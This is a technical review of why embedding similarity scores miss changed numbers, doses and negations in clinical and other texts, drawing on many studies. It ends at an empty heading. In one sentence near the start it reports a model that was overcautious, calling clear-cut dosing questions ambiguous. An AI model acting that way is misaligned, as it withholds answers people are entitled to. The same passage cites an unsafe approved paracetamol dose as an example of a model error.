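The cancer study also shows why consistency should not be used as a measure of quality. GPT-4o's recommendations varied the most, yet they matched those of the hospital's specialist team in 72.9% of cases, compared with 67.3% for Gemini 3 Pro, the most consistent model. That difference is small, but Shyr and colleagues ran a much larger test and found that repeatability did not correlate with diagnostic accuracy. They ran three models 100 times on each of 608 diagnostic cases with each of five prompts, producing 912,000 outputs.

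Repeated generation is the right method for measuring how much a model's answers vary when nothing about the patient has changed. A single answer cannot reveal that a chatbot would have given an 11-fold different dose on the next attempt. Repetition is also a useful screen for errors, because when two answers give incompatible doses, either at least one is wrong or the guideline allows both. But it cannot detect a mistake that the model makes every time.

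*Can I Take Another Dose?* (Kousar, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured how common such mistakes are. The researchers collected 230 everyday questions about whether an adult can take a given dose of acetaminophen (paracetamol) or ibuprofen, and two annotators used the dosing rules on the product labels to mark each one yes, no or ambiguous. Eight models answered every question five times. Consistency was the share of the five answers that matched the most common one, and accuracy was how often the most common answer was right.

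For all eight models, consistency was 25 to 40 percentage points higher than accuracy. GPT-5.6-terra had the highest consistency, 93.6%, but its accuracy was 54.8%, partly because it was overcautious and often called a question ambiguous when the label gave a clear answer. GPT-4o-mini, whose consistency was 92.6%, erred more dangerously by approving 48.2% of the doses that the rules prohibit. In one case, it approved taking 2,000 mg of paracetamol at once, twice a day, because the daily total stayed within 4,000 mg, although the limit for a single dose is 1,000 mg.

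## How a number loses weight between the text and the score

None of the repeated-output studies changed just one number in a text and measured the effect on the score. But there is good reason, much of it arithmetic, to expect a small effect. For example, replacing "50%" with "70%" in the walking plan for the 68-year-old woman would leave every other word unchanged.

### Numbers as tokens

The tokenizer of all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which comes from BERT, has a fixed vocabulary that includes common short numbers. It splits "50%" into "50" and "%", so the edit replaces one token. It breaks rarer numbers into pieces and always splits at punctuation, so "1.3" becomes three tokens while "13" is one. When Claude made a tenfold error in the meropenem answer by misplacing the decimal point, it replaced a few very common tokens with one common token.

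Each token starts with a vector that the model learned in training. The vocabulary doesn't record that 70 is larger than 50 or close to 69, so the model can learn this only from the texts in which the numbers appeared. Since "50" and "70" appear in similar contexts (percentages, ages, prices), their vectors are likely to be similar.

Some newer models split every number into single digits, which doesn't solve the problem. Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, took random numbers between −1,000 and 1,000 and checked whether the similarity of their embeddings followed their values or their spelling. They measured spelling by the number of single-character edits needed to turn one number into the other, so 50 is as close to 70 as it is to 51, while 99 and 100 are three edits apart. In 19 of the 24 models tested, similarity followed spelling more closely than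 value. all-MiniLM-L6-v2 was an exception, but its rank correlation with value was only 0.28.

After the text passes through the model's layers, the vector for "70" also depends on the words "maximum heart rate" next to it, and the vectors for those words depend a little on "70".

### Dilution

The next step is pooling, which is a plain average in Hugging Face's code for the model. The rescaling that follows does not affect the cosine similarity.

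Suppose the text has n tokens and the average of their vectors is e. The edit changes one token's vector by d and leaves the others alone. The new average is

e′ = e + d/n

Now split d into a part that points along e and a part d⊥ that is perpendicular to it. The first part makes the average slightly longer or shorter, which cosine similarity ignores. The second part tilts it, by an angle of about |d⊥| / (n|e|) in radians. The cosine of a small angle θ is about 1 − θ²/2, so

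cos(e, e′) ≈ 1 − |d⊥|² / (2n²|e|²)

If |d⊥| is twice |e|, this comes to 1 − 2/n², which is 0.995 for a text of 20 tokens and 0.99995 for a text of 200. The factor of two is probably too high. It would hold if the tokens in the text had an average cosine of 1/3 with one another, and if the vector for "70" were no closer to the vector for "50" than to the vector for any other word.

Making the text ten times longer reduces the angle between the two vectors tenfold, from 5.7 degrees to 0.57, but it reduces the drop in the score a hundredfold, because the cosine curve is almost flat near zero degrees. The resulting score is 0.99995, which rounds to 1.000 at the three decimal places Lee reports.

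Real outputs also differ in wording, which makes a changed number even harder to detect. The average similarities in Lee's first study were 0.06 to 0.12 below 1, gaps more than a thousand times larger than a drop of 0.00005. An evaluator who sees a score of 0.91 therefore cannot tell whether the heart-rate target changed.

A number that appears several times affects the score more. If the plan gives the target in its summary, weekly schedule and closing advice, and all three change in the same way, the average moves three times as far and the score drops nine times as much. For 200 tokens, that drop is still only 0.00045.

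Whole sentences lose weight in a similar way. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) treats the embedding of a text as the average of its sentences' embeddings, rescaled to length 1. If there are k sentences and the average cosine distance between them (1 minus their similarity) is C, the average distance between the text and its own sentences is

1 − √(1 − (k − 1)C/k)

When ten sentences have an average distance of 0.7 from one another, a typical sentence has a distance of 0.39 from the text that contains it, which is a similarity of only 0.61. The more varied the sentences, the further the text's embedding lies from each of them. The researchers found the same pattern when they joined ten sentences and embedded them together. An exercise programme that covers walking, lifting, balance, stretching and warning signs is a varied text, and only a sentence or two gives the heart-rate target.

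BERTScore also averages over tokens. If the closest match for the changed token has a similarity of 0.6, recall falls by 0.4/n, or 0.002 for 200 tokens. This is 40 times the drop in the cosine score but still too small to matter. The drop can be even smaller because the match can come from anywhere in the other text, including a "70" that refers to someone's age.

The dilution formula leaves out the fact that, in a real transformer, changing "50" to "70" also changes the vectors of the other tokens. If each of them moved by 5% of |e| in the direction of d⊥, the average of the 200-token text would move by about 6% of |e| instead of 1%, and the score would be 0.998. That part of the movement would not shrink as the text got longer, provided every token moved. But the movements could also point in different directions and mostly cancel. The formula explains why one number tends to have little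 influence, but it can't predict the score that a particular model will give.

### Text beyond the input limit

In a long text, the number may never reach the pooling step, because all-MiniLM-L6-v2 processes only the first 256 word pieces, or roughly 200 words of English. If two prescriptions are identical up to that point and differ in a later dose, they get the same embedding and a similarity of exactly 1. The software doesn't warn the user that it has cut the text.

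The limit is deliberate. The developers trained the model on inputs of at most 128 tokens, according to Hugging Face, and it works worse on long ones. Aarsen, who works on the Sentence Transformers library, tested this on TREC-COVID, a search benchmark with long documents. The results appear in *"max_seq_length": 512 in sentence_bert_config.json*, a discussion on the model's page. Aarsen measured NDCG@10, which is higher when relevant documents rank near the top of the first ten results. Raising the limit from 256 to 512 tokens lowered the score from 0.472 to 0.461, while cutting the input to 32 tokens raised it to 0.597.

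A few words were enough to identify a document's topic, and the rest made it harder to identify. That is fine for a search engine, but in a prescription the dose or the load may well come after the first 32 tokens, or after the first 256.

The limit also depends on how an evaluator loads the model. In *Model Card describes input size as 256 but Tokenizer is using 512*, the user luciancap001 noticed that the tokenizer accepted twice the stated length. Aarsen replied that the 256 limit is a setting in Sentence Transformers, and that code written with the more general Transformers library doesn't apply it. Two research groups can therefore name the same model in their methods but score different amounts of text.

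If Lee embedded each 12-week programme whole with the default settings, the similarity scores compare only the programmes' openings. Claude labelled the intensity from the programme's text without that limit. The stable similarity and the less stable lifting intensity may therefore come from different parts of the programme, in which case we could not infer anything about the intensity from the similarity.

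Other embedding models have longer limits but cut text in the same way. In Mikkelsen's *Effects of Model Choice, Corpus Context, and Post Hoc Correction* (2026), four models given a whole clinical document processed only its first 512 or 2,048 tokens, depending on the model. A longer limit keeps more numbers in the input but gives each one less weight. For a 2,000-token text, the formula gives a drop of 0.0000005.

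### What training rewards

Dilution would matter less if training gave different numbers very different vectors, because d would then be large. The developers trained all-MiniLM-L6-v2 on 1.17 billion pairs of related texts, such as a question and its answer or a paper's title and its abstract. About 726 million of the pairs came from Reddit comments. The training was contrastive, meaning that at each step the developers computed the similarity of every possible combination in a batch of 1,024 pairs and adjusted the model so that the original pairs scored higher than the mismatched ones.

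When an embedding model is trained to pick the right text from among random wrong ones, the topic is nearly always enough to identify the right one. Training would not push "50%" and "70%" apart unless a batch contained two texts that differed only in that number, which is rare with random sampling. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) and Opitz and Michail suggest this kind of training as a likely reason embedding models represent numbers poorly.

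Other models learn from people's similarity ratings, usually on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 5 (the same meaning). These ratings could teach a model that doses matter if the raters gave lower scores to pairs whose doses differed.

*The 2019 n2c2/OHNLP Track on Clinical Semantic Textual Similarity* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2020) describes a competition built on such ratings. The sentence pairs came from patient records at the Mayo Clinic and were chosen because they already shared much of their wording. Two clinical experts independently rated each new pair, and the average of their ratings served as the correct answer. The experts' agreement was moderate, with a weighted kappa of 0.6 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). Thirty-three teams submitted 87 systems, and the best system's scores had a correlation of 0.901 with the experts' ratings.

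Some of the teams questioned the ratings for medications. One pair, rated 3.0, consisted of minocycline, an antibiotic, at 100 mg once a day, and oxycodone, an opioid, at one or two 5 mg tablets every four hours as needed. Another pair, rated 1.0, matched oxycodone with pantoprazole, which reduces stomach acid. One annotator explained that he had seen oxycodone with antibiotics more often than with antacids.

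That is a reasonable way to judge whether two sentences are related, but a patient who took oxycodone instead of minocycline would have an untreated infection and an opioid they didn't need. Two thank-you messages that differed only in whether the clinician was a nurse or a physician scored 4.0, losing a full point for a difference that doesn't affect treatment. A system can match these ratings closely and still judge clinical equivalence poorly.

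Wang and colleagues acknowledge the problem. The two nurses who rated these pairs agreed that pharmacists should help rate drug sentences in future, and that the ratings should take into account doses, indications and how the drugs work.

Kades, Sellner and colleagues (2021), in *Adapting Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers (BERT)*, grouped the training sentences by type, found that their BERT model made its largest errors on prescriptions, and treated those separately. They used existing software to extract the drug, its strength, the number of tablets and the frequency from each prescription. Then they built a graph in which each drug was a point and each line between two drugs had a similarity value learned from the ratings. For two drugs that never appeared together in training, the program combined the values along the shortest path between them. It then adjusted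 the result for differences in strength, number of tablets and frequency.

Adding the graph to one version of the system reduced the mean squared error on medication pairs from 0.70 to 0.58. Adding it to the best version raised the correlation on the whole test set from 0.876 to 0.883. These gains are modest, and they may not come from reading the doses. In five sample pairs, the experts' ratings ranged from 0.5 to 3.0, but the system's predictions with the graph were all between 1.68 and 1.70. On the test set, the graph lowered the average prediction for medication pairs from 2.58 to 1.78, closer to the experts' average of 1.10. Much of the improvement on medication pairs could have come from giving them all lower scores.

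### Crowded embedding spaces

Whether a similarity of 0.96 is high depends on what unrelated texts score under the same model. In many models, all the vectors point in roughly the same direction, a property called anisotropy, so any two texts get a high score.

*Clinical Context Variables Collectively Rival Model Choice in Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Mikkelsen, 2026) reports the average cosine similarity of 1,000 random pairs from a set of 500 transcribed medical documents covering 40 specialties. The last column of the table applies the BERTScore rescaling to a score of 0.96, with that average as the baseline.

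| Model | Average similarity of random pairs | A score of 0.96 after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| BioBERT | 0.950 | 0.20 |
| ClinicalBERT | 0.905 | 0.58 |
| BGE-base | 0.671 | 0.88 |
| OpenAI's small embedding model | 0.462 | 0.93 |
| BioLORD | 0.248 | 0.95 |

For BioBERT, a score of 0.96 is barely higher than two random medical documents would get. BioBERT and ClinicalBERT are versions of BERT with further training on biomedical papers and clinical notes, so an evaluator might choose them for medical text. But that training taught them to predict missing words, not to compare documents. Mikkelsen's second study compared the original BERT with BGE-base, which has the same architecture plus training for search. The original BERT gave random pairs an average score of 0.926 and was far worse at finding the right document. Mikkelsen concludes that the training objective matters more than the medical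 vocabulary, although the models differ in other ways too.

Pooling makes the crowding worse. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) models each token vector as a shared direction μ plus random noise. Averaging leaves μ alone and cancels much of the noise, so the longer a text is, the closer its embedding lies to μ. For two texts of m and n tokens, the expected similarity is roughly

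1 / √((1 + c/m)(1 + c/n))

where c is the average squared length of a token's noise divided by the squared length of μ. If two random tokens have a cosine of 0.5, then c = 1. Two unrelated texts of 10 tokens each would then score 0.91, and two of 200 tokens would score 0.995. Words that occur in every text have a similar effect, and the researchers behind *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Summarization* (2025) stopped using averages for this reason. They used the vector of a special token at the start of the text instead.

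In real text, the effect of length on similarity scores varies by model. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) reports that random pairs of online comments had an average cosine similarity of 0.879 under the model DeBERTa when both had fewer than 15 words, and 0.970 when both had more than 120. The researchers also cut the same comments to different lengths, so that only length varied. With BGE, a measure of similarity across the whole collection rose from 0.452 at ten words to 0.612 at 150 words, but with the sentence encoder mpnet it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151.

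Crowding is therefore not universal. In *Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance*, Heckmann, Vermillet and colleagues (2026) compared written explanations of whether a drug had caused a patient's symptoms. When they checked for crowding, explanations answering unrelated questions scored only about 0.30–0.40, so they left out the correction they had prepared. Their model, a multilingual version of mpnet, had contrastive training. All-MiniLM-L6-v2 did too, so Lee's scores may also have a low baseline for random texts.

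Opitz and Michail tested how well similarity tracked physical measurements in 24 models, and the one Heckmann and colleagues used came second to last. A large embedding space therefore does not make a model good with quantities.

Random texts are also too easy a baseline, and even programmes for different patients would not be strict enough. To judge whether a score can rule out a changed dose, an evaluator needs to compare a text with a copy in which only the dose is different. The evaluator also can't reuse a cut-off from another study. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (Kersting, Castelli and colleagues, 2026) used cosine distance to detect unsupported answers about US regulations and new writing in a library of old books. The best cut-offs were 0.20 for the answers, 0.42 for pairs of sentences from the books and 0.494 for whole books.

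Correcting for crowding helps with dilution, but not enough. Suppose an evaluator could subtract the shared direction μ from every embedding. Under the same model of tokens, two 200-token texts that differ in one token would still share 199 of their 200 noise terms, so their similarity would be about 1 − 1/200, or 0.995. The drop from 1 is a hundred times larger than without the correction, but 0.995 would still pass any ordinary cut-off. Corrections can also make results worse. Mikkelsen tried whitening, which evens out the spread of the embeddings in all directions. It improved search for models without search training but slightly worsened it for models with that training.

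### Missing or underweighted

Two texts with different doses can get a high score for two reasons. The vector may no longer contain the number. This is certain when the number lies beyond the input limit, and it could also happen if the model gave "50" and "70" nearly the same vector. Or the vector may contain the number, but cosine similarity gives it little weight.

Suppose an embedding of length 1 had one coordinate that tracked exercise intensity, and the edit moved it from 0.02 to 0.03 while the other coordinates stayed the same. The cosine similarity would be about 0.99995, as in the 200-token example. A comparison that used only that coordinate would show a 50% increase. In this case the embedding still contains the information, and a better comparison could recover it, as long as rewording the text didn't move the same coordinate just as much.

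The evidence so far counts against a simple version of this second explanation. When Opitz and Michail let a linear model learn which coordinates to weight, average rank agreement with real physical distances rose only from 33 to 36 out of 100, and all-MiniLM-L6-v2 did not improve at all. A linear model can miss information stored nonlinearly, so this does not prove that the quantities are missing. But their test phrases, such as "5 meters", were only a few tokens long, which leaves little room for dilution, so the trouble with numbers seems to begin before pooling in many of these models.

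## Controlled tests of numbers in embeddings

The most direct way to test whether an embedding reflects a number is to change only that number. Deng, Duan and colleagues did this on a large scale in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, using EmbedNum-1K, a set of 1,000 finance questions, each with two answers that differ only in a number. For example, the question "Which stocks have a P/E ratio above 200?" comes with "Stock ABC has a P/E of 220" and "Stock ABC has a P/E of 180". (The P/E ratio is a share's price divided by the company's earnings per share.) An embedding model gets a question right if the question has a higher cosine similarity with the correct answer than with the wrong one, so guessing would score 50%.

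To build the set, Deng and colleagues took real questions from the finance industry and kept those with exactly one number and no dates. DeepSeek-V3.1, an LLM, then turned "above" questions into "below" questions and vice versa, and wrote the answers. Half of the questions therefore ask for a larger number and half for a smaller one. The researchers also made 17 versions of the set with the numbers in other formats, and ran 13 embedding models on all 18 versions.

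Average accuracy was 54%. The table shows four of the models and five of the formats.

| Model | Whole numbers, 1–999 | One digit (8) | Four digits (3035) | Tenths (0.8) | Percentages (8%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM-L6 | 50.6% | 50.2% | 50.4% | 51.4% | 51.4% |
| OpenAI's small embedding model | 52.7% | 50.8% | 50.6% | 67.6% | 55.0% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 53.7% | 62.5% | 52.3% | 69.2% | 69.9% |
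| NV-Embed-v2 | 52.1% | 62.0% | 49.1% | 74.2% | 66.6% |
| Average of all 13 | 51.9% | 55.9% | 50.0% | 61.6% | 59.7% |

None of the 18 results for MiniLM-L6, the model Lee used to compare exercise programmes, differed significantly from the 50% expected by chance. The best result in the study was NV-Embed-v2's 74.2% on tenths. Models built from LLMs averaged 56%, and the smaller BERT-type models averaged 51%. When the models had 100 candidates per question, 53% of the best model's top five answers were correct, still close to the 50% expected by chance.

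Deng and colleagues found that accuracy fell as the numbers gained significant digits. It also depended on the position of the decimal point. For numbers with one significant digit, average accuracy was 61.6% for those like 0.8, 55.9% for 8, 54.9% for 80, 51.9% for 800 and 50.5% for 8000. If this pattern holds for medical text, a 0.5 mg dose is in the format that embeddings handle best, and a 1,200 mg dose of meropenem is in one of the worst. Spelling numbers out as words raised accuracy for most models, but by at most three percentage points.

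### "Above" and "below"

Most models did much better on "above" questions than on "below" questions. One of the LLM-based models, gte-Qwen2, got 67% of the "above" questions right and 35% of the "below" questions. Deng and colleagues take this as a sign that embeddings are more reliable for some comparisons than for others.

A simpler explanation is that gte-Qwen2 tended to favour the larger number whichever word the question used. It did so 67% of the time when the question said "above" and 65% of the time when it said "below", where the larger number is the wrong answer. If the word had no effect, a model's accuracies on the two types of question would add up to 100%. For the 13 models, they add up to between 100% and 107%.

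A score near 50% therefore does not mean that the two answers have interchangeable embeddings. If they did, gte-Qwen2 could not have chosen the larger number two-thirds of the time. Its embeddings reflect size to some degree, but this raises the score only if they also capture the direction of the comparison. MiniLM-L6 scored 53% on "above" and 47% on "below", so it chose the larger number slightly more often, but the difference is too small to distinguish from chance.

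### Choosing an answer and noticing a change

Checking whether two outputs are consistent requires less of an embedding model than EmbedNum-1K does. The model only has to give a 20% stake and a 5% stake clearly different embeddings, whereas answering "Who owns over 15% of the company?" requires it to place the 20% stake on the right side of a threshold.

A model could separate two answers and still fail to match the question to the correct one. Suppose the question has a similarity of 0.70 with the correct answer and 0.71 with the wrong one, and the two answers have a similarity of 0.60 with each other. The model gets the question wrong, but a consistency check with any ordinary cut-off would flag the two answers as different. Deng and colleagues do not report the similarity between paired answers, which such a check would use.

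The researchers' closest experiment tested the effect of context. They wrote 1,000 versions of one sentence about a shareholder called John Smith, varying the size of his holding from 1 to 1,000, and used Qwen3-Embedding-8B to compare each sentence with the next. The similarity scores clustered near 1. When the researchers embedded the numbers alone, the scores were lower and more spread out. They conclude that the context takes up most of the embedding and weakens the number's influence on it, which fits the dilution arithmetic.

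But this experiment only compares neighbouring numbers. Holdings of 400 and 401 are nearly the same, so a similarity near 1 may be correct, just as an evaluator would want 50% and 51% of maximum heart rate to match. A similarity near 1 between 400 and 800 would be worrying, but the experiment doesn't include such pairs.

Deng and colleagues also stripped the context from the questions, leaving "Which number is above 200?" with the answers "220" and "180". This raised accuracy by one to six points for the LLM-based models. The BERT-type models stayed at chance, with MiniLM-L6 moving from 50% to 51%, so context can't be the only problem. *Dense Retrievers Can Fail on Simple Queries* (2025) also reports that embeddings of short image captions sometimes fail to capture information the captions plainly state.

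Opitz and Michail ran a test that is closer to what a consistency check does. They took phrases such as "2 meters" and checked whether quantities nearer in size had higher similarity. For example, "2 meters" should be more similar to "2.5 meters" than to "7 meters". MiniLM-L6 ordered 69.7% of the pairs correctly, and the best of the 24 models ordered 75.4% correctly, against 50% by chance. So a model that scored at chance on EmbedNum-1K carries some information about size when the phrase is short and there is no "above" or "below" to interpret.

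Even so, it got almost a third of the pairs wrong, and some of the errors follow a pattern. In two widely used models, 2.5 was more similar to 7.5 than to 3, whether the unit was metres, kilograms, litres or seconds. Opitz and Michail suggest that shared spelling is the reason. They did not test milligrams, but if the pattern held there, tripling a 2.5 mg dose would reduce similarity less than raising it to 3 mg.

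*MoMaTune* (2026) reports a related weakness in embeddings of numerical records. The researchers changed one digit at a time and measured how far the embedding moved. Changing the first digit alters a number's value 1,000 times as much as the same change to the fourth, but across seven models it moved the embedding only 1.12 to 2.14 times as far. A similarity score might therefore separate 1,200 mg from 2,200 mg only slightly more than it separates 1,200 mg from 1,201 mg.

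### The probing table

An embedding can contain a number that cosine similarity underweights, so Deng and colleagues also tried to recover the numbers from the embeddings. They fitted a linear regression to 70% of the answer embeddings, used it to predict the numbers in the other 30%, and reported the adjusted R² of its predictions.

Ordinary R² is 1 minus the ratio of the squared prediction errors to the squared deviations from the average. A value of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than predicting the average every time, and a negative value is worse than that. The adjusted version penalises a regression for using many predictors:

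adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²) × (n − 1) / (n − p − 1)

Here n is the number of cases and p the number of predictors, which in this experiment are the coordinates of the embedding.

All 13 reported values are above 1 in both the preprint and the published version. No measure of fit should exceed 1, but this formula can give such values when there are more predictors than test cases, because its denominator becomes negative. The penalty then raises the score, and for a given embedding size a worse fit scores higher. The highest value, 4.98 for MiniLM-L6, is possible only with fewer than 385 test answers. That is consistent with a test set of 300 (30% of 1,000) and rules out a test set of 600, which the researchers would have had if they had used both answers to every question.

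With n = 300, we can solve the formula for ordinary R²:

| Model | Coordinates | Reported adjusted R² | Ordinary R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM-L6 | 384 | 4.98 | −0.13 |
| finance-embeddings | 768 | 1.99 | −0.55 |
| RoBERTa | 768 | 1.25 | 0.61 |
| MPNet | 768 | 1.15 | 0.76 |
| SimCSE | 768 | 1.13 | 0.80 |
| gte-Qwen2 | 3,584 | 1.03 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 4,096 | 1.02 | 0.75 |
| Five other models, including NV-Embed-v2 | 4,096 | 1.01 | 0.87 |
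| OpenAI's small embedding model | 1,536 | 1.03 | 0.88 |

The last column is approximate, because the published figures have only two decimals. A reported 1.01 could mean anything from 0.81 to 0.94.

Deng and colleagues took the high values to be good and concluded that numbers are easier to recover from the BERT-type models. This surprised them because the LLM-based models had answered more questions correctly, and they went on to doubt whether probing is a reliable test. The recalculated figures reverse their conclusion, with the LLM-based models averaging about 0.8 and the BERT-type models about 0.3, the same order as in the question test. The order doesn't hold for every pair of models, since SimCSE and MPNet both score higher than gte-Qwen2.

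The recalculated figures do not rank the models reliably either. The regression had about 700 training cases, and plain linear regression tends to predict worst when the number of predictors is close to the number of training cases, as it is for the models with 768 coordinates. The −0.55 for finance-embeddings may therefore reflect the regression more than the embeddings. For MiniLM-L6, though, the negative value agrees with its chance-level accuracy on the questions, as neither test found the number in its embeddings of these sentences.

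### Recoverable numbers

The recalculated table suggests that larger models' embeddings usually encode the number. *Language Models Do Not Embed Numbers Continuously* (Davies, Nzoyem and colleagues, 2025) found the same for bare numbers in seven commercial models from Google, OpenAI and Voyage AI. For numbers between 0 and 1, a linear regression recovered the value with an R² of at least 0.95 in every model, even when the numbers had 20 decimal places.

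Davies and colleagues then used principal component analysis to test how much of the embedding a number's value accounts for. This method finds the direction in which a set of vectors varies most, then the next, and so on. Because the inputs differed only in size, the researchers expected nearly all the variation to lie along one direction. The first direction accounted for only 3% to 36% of it, depending on the model and the number of decimals.

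Davies and colleagues call the rest of the variance noise, which may be too strong, because some of it could reflect which digits a number contains, or a curved path through the space that still keeps the numbers in order. The result still matters for similarity scores. When vectors have length 1, their cosine similarity is 1 minus half the squared distance between them, and the average squared distance divides among the directions in proportion to their variance. If the direction that tracks size has 20% of the variance, it contributes 20% of the average drop in similarity between two numbers, and the other directions contribute 80%.

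Even before the current models, embeddings contained information that simple comparisons missed. Wallace, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?*, trained small networks to pick the largest of five numbers from their vectors alone, a task where guessing would succeed 20% of the time. With GloVe, a set of fixed word vectors, the networks succeeded 90% of the time for numbers up to 99 and 72% for numbers up to 9,999. With BERT, the figures were 95% and 52%. Wallace and colleagues suspect that BERT does worse on large numbers because it splits them into pieces. The networks also did badly on numbers outside their training range.

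In one of their controls, the vectors came from an untrained character-reading network with random weights. A probe trained on those vectors still reached 97% accuracy on the small numbers and 84% on the large ones, because the vectors retained the digits. A successful probe therefore shows that the embedding kept the number, but not whether two texts with different numbers will get different similarity scores.

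### Training that targets numbers

More training on text from the relevant field does not seem to help with numbers. Fin-E5, a version of e5-mistral with extra training on financial text, did no better than the original on these questions.

A small medical comparison found a similar problem with negation rather than numbers. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) scored short phrases from medical reports with three embedding models, one of them a medical version of Google's embeddinggemma. The medical model gave "renal cell carcinoma" and its abbreviation "RCC" a similarity of 0.74, while all-MiniLM-L6-v2 gave them 0.06. But the medical model also gave "no evidence of tumour" and "evidence of tumour" a similarity of 0.96, so two opposite findings scored higher than two names for the same cancer. The researchers still chose this model because it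 handled medical terms well, but warned that high similarity does not always correspond to clinical equivalence.

*QureRadEmbed* (2026), a paper on radiology reports, also notes that general-purpose training does not specify how much a mismatched measurement should matter to a clinician. Training that rewards attention to numbers helps. In *NumColBERT*, Fujimaki and Kato (2026) modified ColBERT, a search model that matches texts token by token, much as BERTScore does. They added a component that can increase the weight of number tokens in the query, and trained the model to score sentences that meet a numeric condition above those that don't.

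*Numbers Matter! Bringing Quantity-awareness to Retrieval Systems* (2024) introduced MedQuant, a test set of 210 queries over about 153,000 sentences from medical records. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same kind of data gave an NDCG@10 of 0.44, and the number-aware version reached 0.50. On the financial counterpart, the score rose from 0.50 to 0.59.

These are useful gains, but 0.50 is still far from the maximum of 1. Some of the gain may come from matching units. A training variant that rewarded only the right unit, whatever the value, did as well as the variants that checked the value, although another part of the training still covered the full condition. When trained on the financial data alone, the model was noticeably worse than standard ColBERT at ordinary web search, but mixing in general data recovered most of the loss.

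### Changed numbers and changed nouns

None of the embedding tests above compares the effect of a changed number with that of harmless rewording. A study of machine translation does.

In *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) tested COMET by using it to choose among 100 candidate translations of each sentence. COMET is a neural metric that embeds a translation, its source and a reference, then predicts the rating a person would give the translation. For a German sentence about a musician who left his band in 1970, the highest-scoring candidate gave the year as 1980.

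They made one small change at a time to human translations between German and English, either adding, removing or replacing a single character or swapping a whole word or number. Changing a number lowered the COMET score by 0.037 on average, compared with 0.068 for a name and 0.232 for an ordinary noun. The drops may have been small partly because each text was scored against imperfect machine-made candidates. When they used human translations as the references instead, the drops grew to 0.068, 0.123 and 0.360 respectively.

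They also had a second human translation of every sentence. Replacing the first with the second raised or lowered the score by 0.111 on average. A wrong number therefore changed the score about a third as much as an ordinary difference between two translators. A cut-off strict enough to catch most wrong numbers would also have rejected many good translations.

The study covers one metric and one language pair, and COMET does more than compare vectors, so the figures don't apply to cosine similarity between clinical texts. Unlike COMET, older metrics that count shared words or characters penalised changed numbers more than changed nouns.

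Amrhein and Sennrich then tried to fix COMET by retraining it. They added 61,000 translations with a deliberately wrong number or name and a lower rating to about 640,000 rated translations. With the largest penalty they tried, the retrained metric was more sensitive to several kinds of number and name error than to the matching change in a noun. But it was still much less sensitive to one replaced digit, which can turn 50% into 70%, than to one replaced letter in a noun.

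## Planted and real errors in clinical text

Several research groups have planted mistakes in real clinical reports and measured how far the similarity score falls. A useful score should fall further for a mistake than for harmless rewording. Most of this work uses radiology reports, which are short and whose meaning often depends on a measurement, a side of the body or the word "no".

### Measurements in chest X-ray reports

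*ReEvalMed* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) built 400 pairs of texts from chest X-ray reports. DeepSeek-R1, an LLM, changed one aspect of each original, such as the location, severity or size of a finding, and clinicians checked every pair. Half of the changes were errors that could affect the patient's care, and half were harmless.

In the size and distance category, one serious error changes a 3 cm mass to a 9 cm mass. Doctors use a tumour's size to stage lung cancer, and Li and colleagues note that overstating a 3 cm mass could raise the stage and lead doctors to give up on surgery that might have cured the patient. One harmless change in the same category puts the tip of a breathing tube within 0.9 cm, instead of 1 cm, of the point where the windpipe divides.

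They scored the pairs with nine metrics. The table shows the average scores, out of 100, from five of these metrics for pairs in the size and distance category.

| Metric | What it compares | Serious errors | Harmless changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | Token embeddings | 99.12 | 93.81 |
| BLEU | Shared runs of words | 91.60 | 49.11 |
| RadGraph-F1 | Extracted findings and the relations between them | 92.01 | 64.33 |
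| CheXbert-F1 | Labels for 14 chest conditions | 94.38 | 94.95 |
| GREEN | Errors identified by a language model | 83.87 | 90.00 |

BERTScore was more than five points higher for the serious errors than for the harmless changes. GREEN, which uses a language model to look for clinically significant errors, scored the harmless changes higher. CheXbert-F1 barely distinguished the two groups, which is unsurprising because it assigns the same labels to a 3 cm mass and a 9 cm mass.

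Li and colleagues divided the pairs into 20 groups by aspect and, for some aspects, by type of error. The average BERTScore was also higher for serious errors than for harmless ones in 19 of these groups. The exception was omitted locations, where serious errors averaged 97.27 and harmless ones 97.35.

The comparison is unfair, though, because the two kinds of pair differ in length. Li and colleagues kept most of the surrounding report in the pairs with serious errors. In the harmless pairs they cut the context, sometimes down to the altered phrase, so that shared text would not inflate the scores. As calculated earlier, replacing one token in a text of n tokens lowers similarity by 0.4/n, so a text of 45 tokens would score about 99.1 and a fragment of six or seven about 94. The same edit could therefore produce both averages in the table, and length alone may explain the gap.

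Even by itself, the 99.12 means that texts with a serious error of size or distance were, on average, nearly identical by BERTScore. Buskila interpreted lower scores, 0.94 to 0.97, as a sign of paraphrase. BERTScores from different underlying models aren't strictly comparable, but a cut-off anywhere in that range would accept a serious error with the average score here.

The size category also mixes inaccurate measurements with omissions and invented details. One serious error replaces "3 cm" with "very large", and one harmless change adds a normal heart-size ratio of 0.49 to a report about broken ribs. Each average covers only ten pairs, so a few unusual pairs could shift it.

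GREEN's success with sizes may also be partly due to luck. Over all 400 pairs, it averaged 74.30 for serious errors and 74.76 for harmless changes, and it scored the harmless changes higher in only 10 of the 20 groups. For severity, it consistently got the order wrong. Invented findings that made a report seriously misleading about severity averaged 82.73, while harmless additions averaged 56.67.

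In a smaller test, Li and colleagues took four reports and made five increasingly serious versions of each. Every metric's average score rose from the versions with minor, clinically unimportant factual changes, which had altered more of the text, to the versions with one serious error. Scores rose again from versions with several serious errors to versions that contradicted themselves, because a contradiction needs only one extra sentence. In both cases, the scores followed how much text had changed instead of how important the changes were.

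### Reversed findings and wrong vertebrae

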